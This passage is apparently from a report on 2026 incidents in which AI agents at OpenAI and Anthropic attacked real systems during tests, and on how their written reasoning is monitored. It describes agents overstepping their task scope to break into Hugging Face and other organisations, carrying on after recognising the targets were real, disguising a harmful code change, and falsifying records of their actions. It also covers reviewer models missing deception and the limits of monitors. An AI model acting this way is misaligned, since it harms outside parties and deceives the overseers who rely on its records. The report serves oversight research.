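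Use of the message board at OpenAI was far more common. METR says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 30,000, the 1,200 on the board made up 4%, and a reviewer who picked 20 agents at random would have had a better than even chance of including at least one from the board.

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Fortune (2026) reported that the models "broke out" of their test environment, but Anthropic says they used an open connection and never deliberately tried to escape. Much of the fault lies with the instructions, which were wrong about the internet and set no limits on where to look for the string. A model that believes it is in a simulation has some reason to treat whatever it finds as part of the exercise.

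Judging by the models' written reasoning, this defence is weaker for some runs than for others. In all four of Opus 4.7's runs, its reasoning eventually recognised that the company's system was real, and it continued each time. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package would be unacceptable if the internet was real, then convinced itself that it wasn't, arguing among other things that a system clock showing 2026 proved the environment was staged. The research model concluded late in its run that its target was real and stopped, but it had already broken in. Anthropic sees a pattern consistent with newer models behaving better, but acknowledges that it needs more tests to be confident. The comparison covers only three models, each in a different situation.

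In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

### Reading what agents write while they work

Investigators needed the agents' written reasoning to tell whether an agent had mistaken a real company for a simulated one or had recognized that it was real and carried on. The transcript of a run contains the agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote before each one. A reviewer, usually another language model, checks the transcript for behavior such as deception or attempts to get around restrictions, and people read the passages it marks.

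Reading an agent's reasoning can reverse a judgement based on its actions. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents didn't know they were hacking and may not have considered their behaviour cheating. Hugging Face had reconstructed the attack from traces in its systems, and one of its employees thought the agent had behaved somewhat cautiously and had not been trying to break things. But METR's team read the reasoning and found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. Some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. METR searched all the transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which it tried to.

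METR had more transcripts than its investigators could read. There were about 1,300, many of them several million tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). At around three-quarters of a word per token, a person would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens, and reading even that much of each transcript would take more than 30 years of full-time work. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, so they relied on agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which used about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided.

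These reviewing agents made mistakes that people took some time to spot. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. When an agent had disguised a harmful change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent description, the reviewer failed to say plainly that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but isn't confident that METR would have noticed.

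Agents had also altered some of the evidence. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which the record of an action was partly false. These were small, obvious experiments, though METR acknowledges that it might have missed a careful forgery. OpenAI reported on the same day that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both statements can be true if those logs differ from the ones METR received, but neither organisation explains the difference.

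The agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning, even while planning to falsify their actions. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on the content of the reasoning, so the models had never learned that anyone would judge it. The reasoning was therefore probably a more accurate record in this incident than the list of actions.

OpenAI now intends to monitor written reasoning wherever its models have access to tools. Before the attack, it had concentrated on agents that its staff used for programming and had monitored research and testing less closely. This limits METR's reassuring conclusion from June, because the incidents that OpenAI had caught and shared were evidence that monitoring worked in the areas it watched most closely, and the attack came from elsewhere.

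OpenAI claims that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This may well be true, but the company improved its searches after learning what had happened, and any detector should detect the case it was built around. An earlier alert would also have helped only if staff had responded differently than they did on 27 June, when they investigated but let the run continue. OpenAI has therefore changed its rule so that staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

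The number of false alarms will determine whether people can follow that rule. Suppose a monitor had checked Anthropic's 141,006 runs and flagged all six bad ones, along with one in every 1,000 of the others. Staff would have received about 147 alerts, 96% of them false. OpenAI's account doesn't include a false alarm rate.

Monitorability is how well a reader can detect misbehaviour from what a model writes. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that the monitorability of written reasoning had decreased. This means reviewers now notice a smaller share of the misbehaviour, so a fall in reported problems would be weaker evidence that the models behave better.

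### A release that OpenAI called off

In late September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users authorised during internal tests. People inside the company found this fault in the model's learned behaviour before the public had access.

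OpenAI had also received a warning before releasing GPT-4o, but the testers who gave it could not say exactly what was wrong. Whether a model stays within its authorised scope is a more definite question, and a company can count the failures. The decision also came two months after the Hugging Face attack, when nobody at OpenAI could regard an agent exceeding its task as a minor matter. It is hard to say whether the clearer question or the timing made the difference.

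When a release is cancelled, nobody finds out how the model would have behaved in use, so it remains unclear whether the tests exaggerated the problem. People found out within three days that the GPT-4o decision was wrong, because the model was in use.

### What companies report and what they leave out

The developers supplied most of the evidence in these cases and had some control over the rest. OpenAI had to approve METR's June evaluation before publication. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions based on confidential information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report on the August investigation. METR says that nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where it notes otherwise in the report. It also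 admits that it was aware while drafting that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again.

OpenAI also decided what the August investigation would cover. METR gives the period as 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune (2026) gives it as 7 to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The May warnings fell outside the period, and OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside the scope, so the account of what staff saw on 27 June and why they let the run continue comes from OpenAI alone. Outside investigators confirmed a good deal about what the agents did but very little about how people checked them.

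Early accounts also changed. OpenAI's first announcement, OpenAI (2026), was updated on 29 July and 26 August, and the estimated number of attacking agents rose from one or two to about 700. METR's investigators revised their reports as OpenAI gave them more data. They had started with about 285 transcripts, and for a while they mistook the name of one of the leading agents for a project phase. Anthropic corrected its July post on 3 August, but only to fix the name of the test in OpenAI's incident.

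Each discovery helped bring about the next. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and its announcement helped OpenAI connect its own alert with the attack. OpenAI's announcement then led Anthropic to search its records. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion, just as the organisations in Anthropic's cases did not notice theirs, OpenAI and Anthropic might have taken much longer to learn what their agents had done. Other developers may have similar incidents in transcripts that nobody has searched.

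These reports don't provide a success rate for inspection either. Companies have little reason to write at length about a fault that a reviewer noticed and fixed on the first day, and they can't write about one that everyone missed. Three of the cases also come from tests of programming or hacking, two of them with safeguards deliberately turned off. OpenAI reports that the instructions and software it uses for customers can reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. That figure is preliminary and comes from a test OpenAI built after the attack, but it is a good reason not to assume that agents in ordinary use behave as these did.
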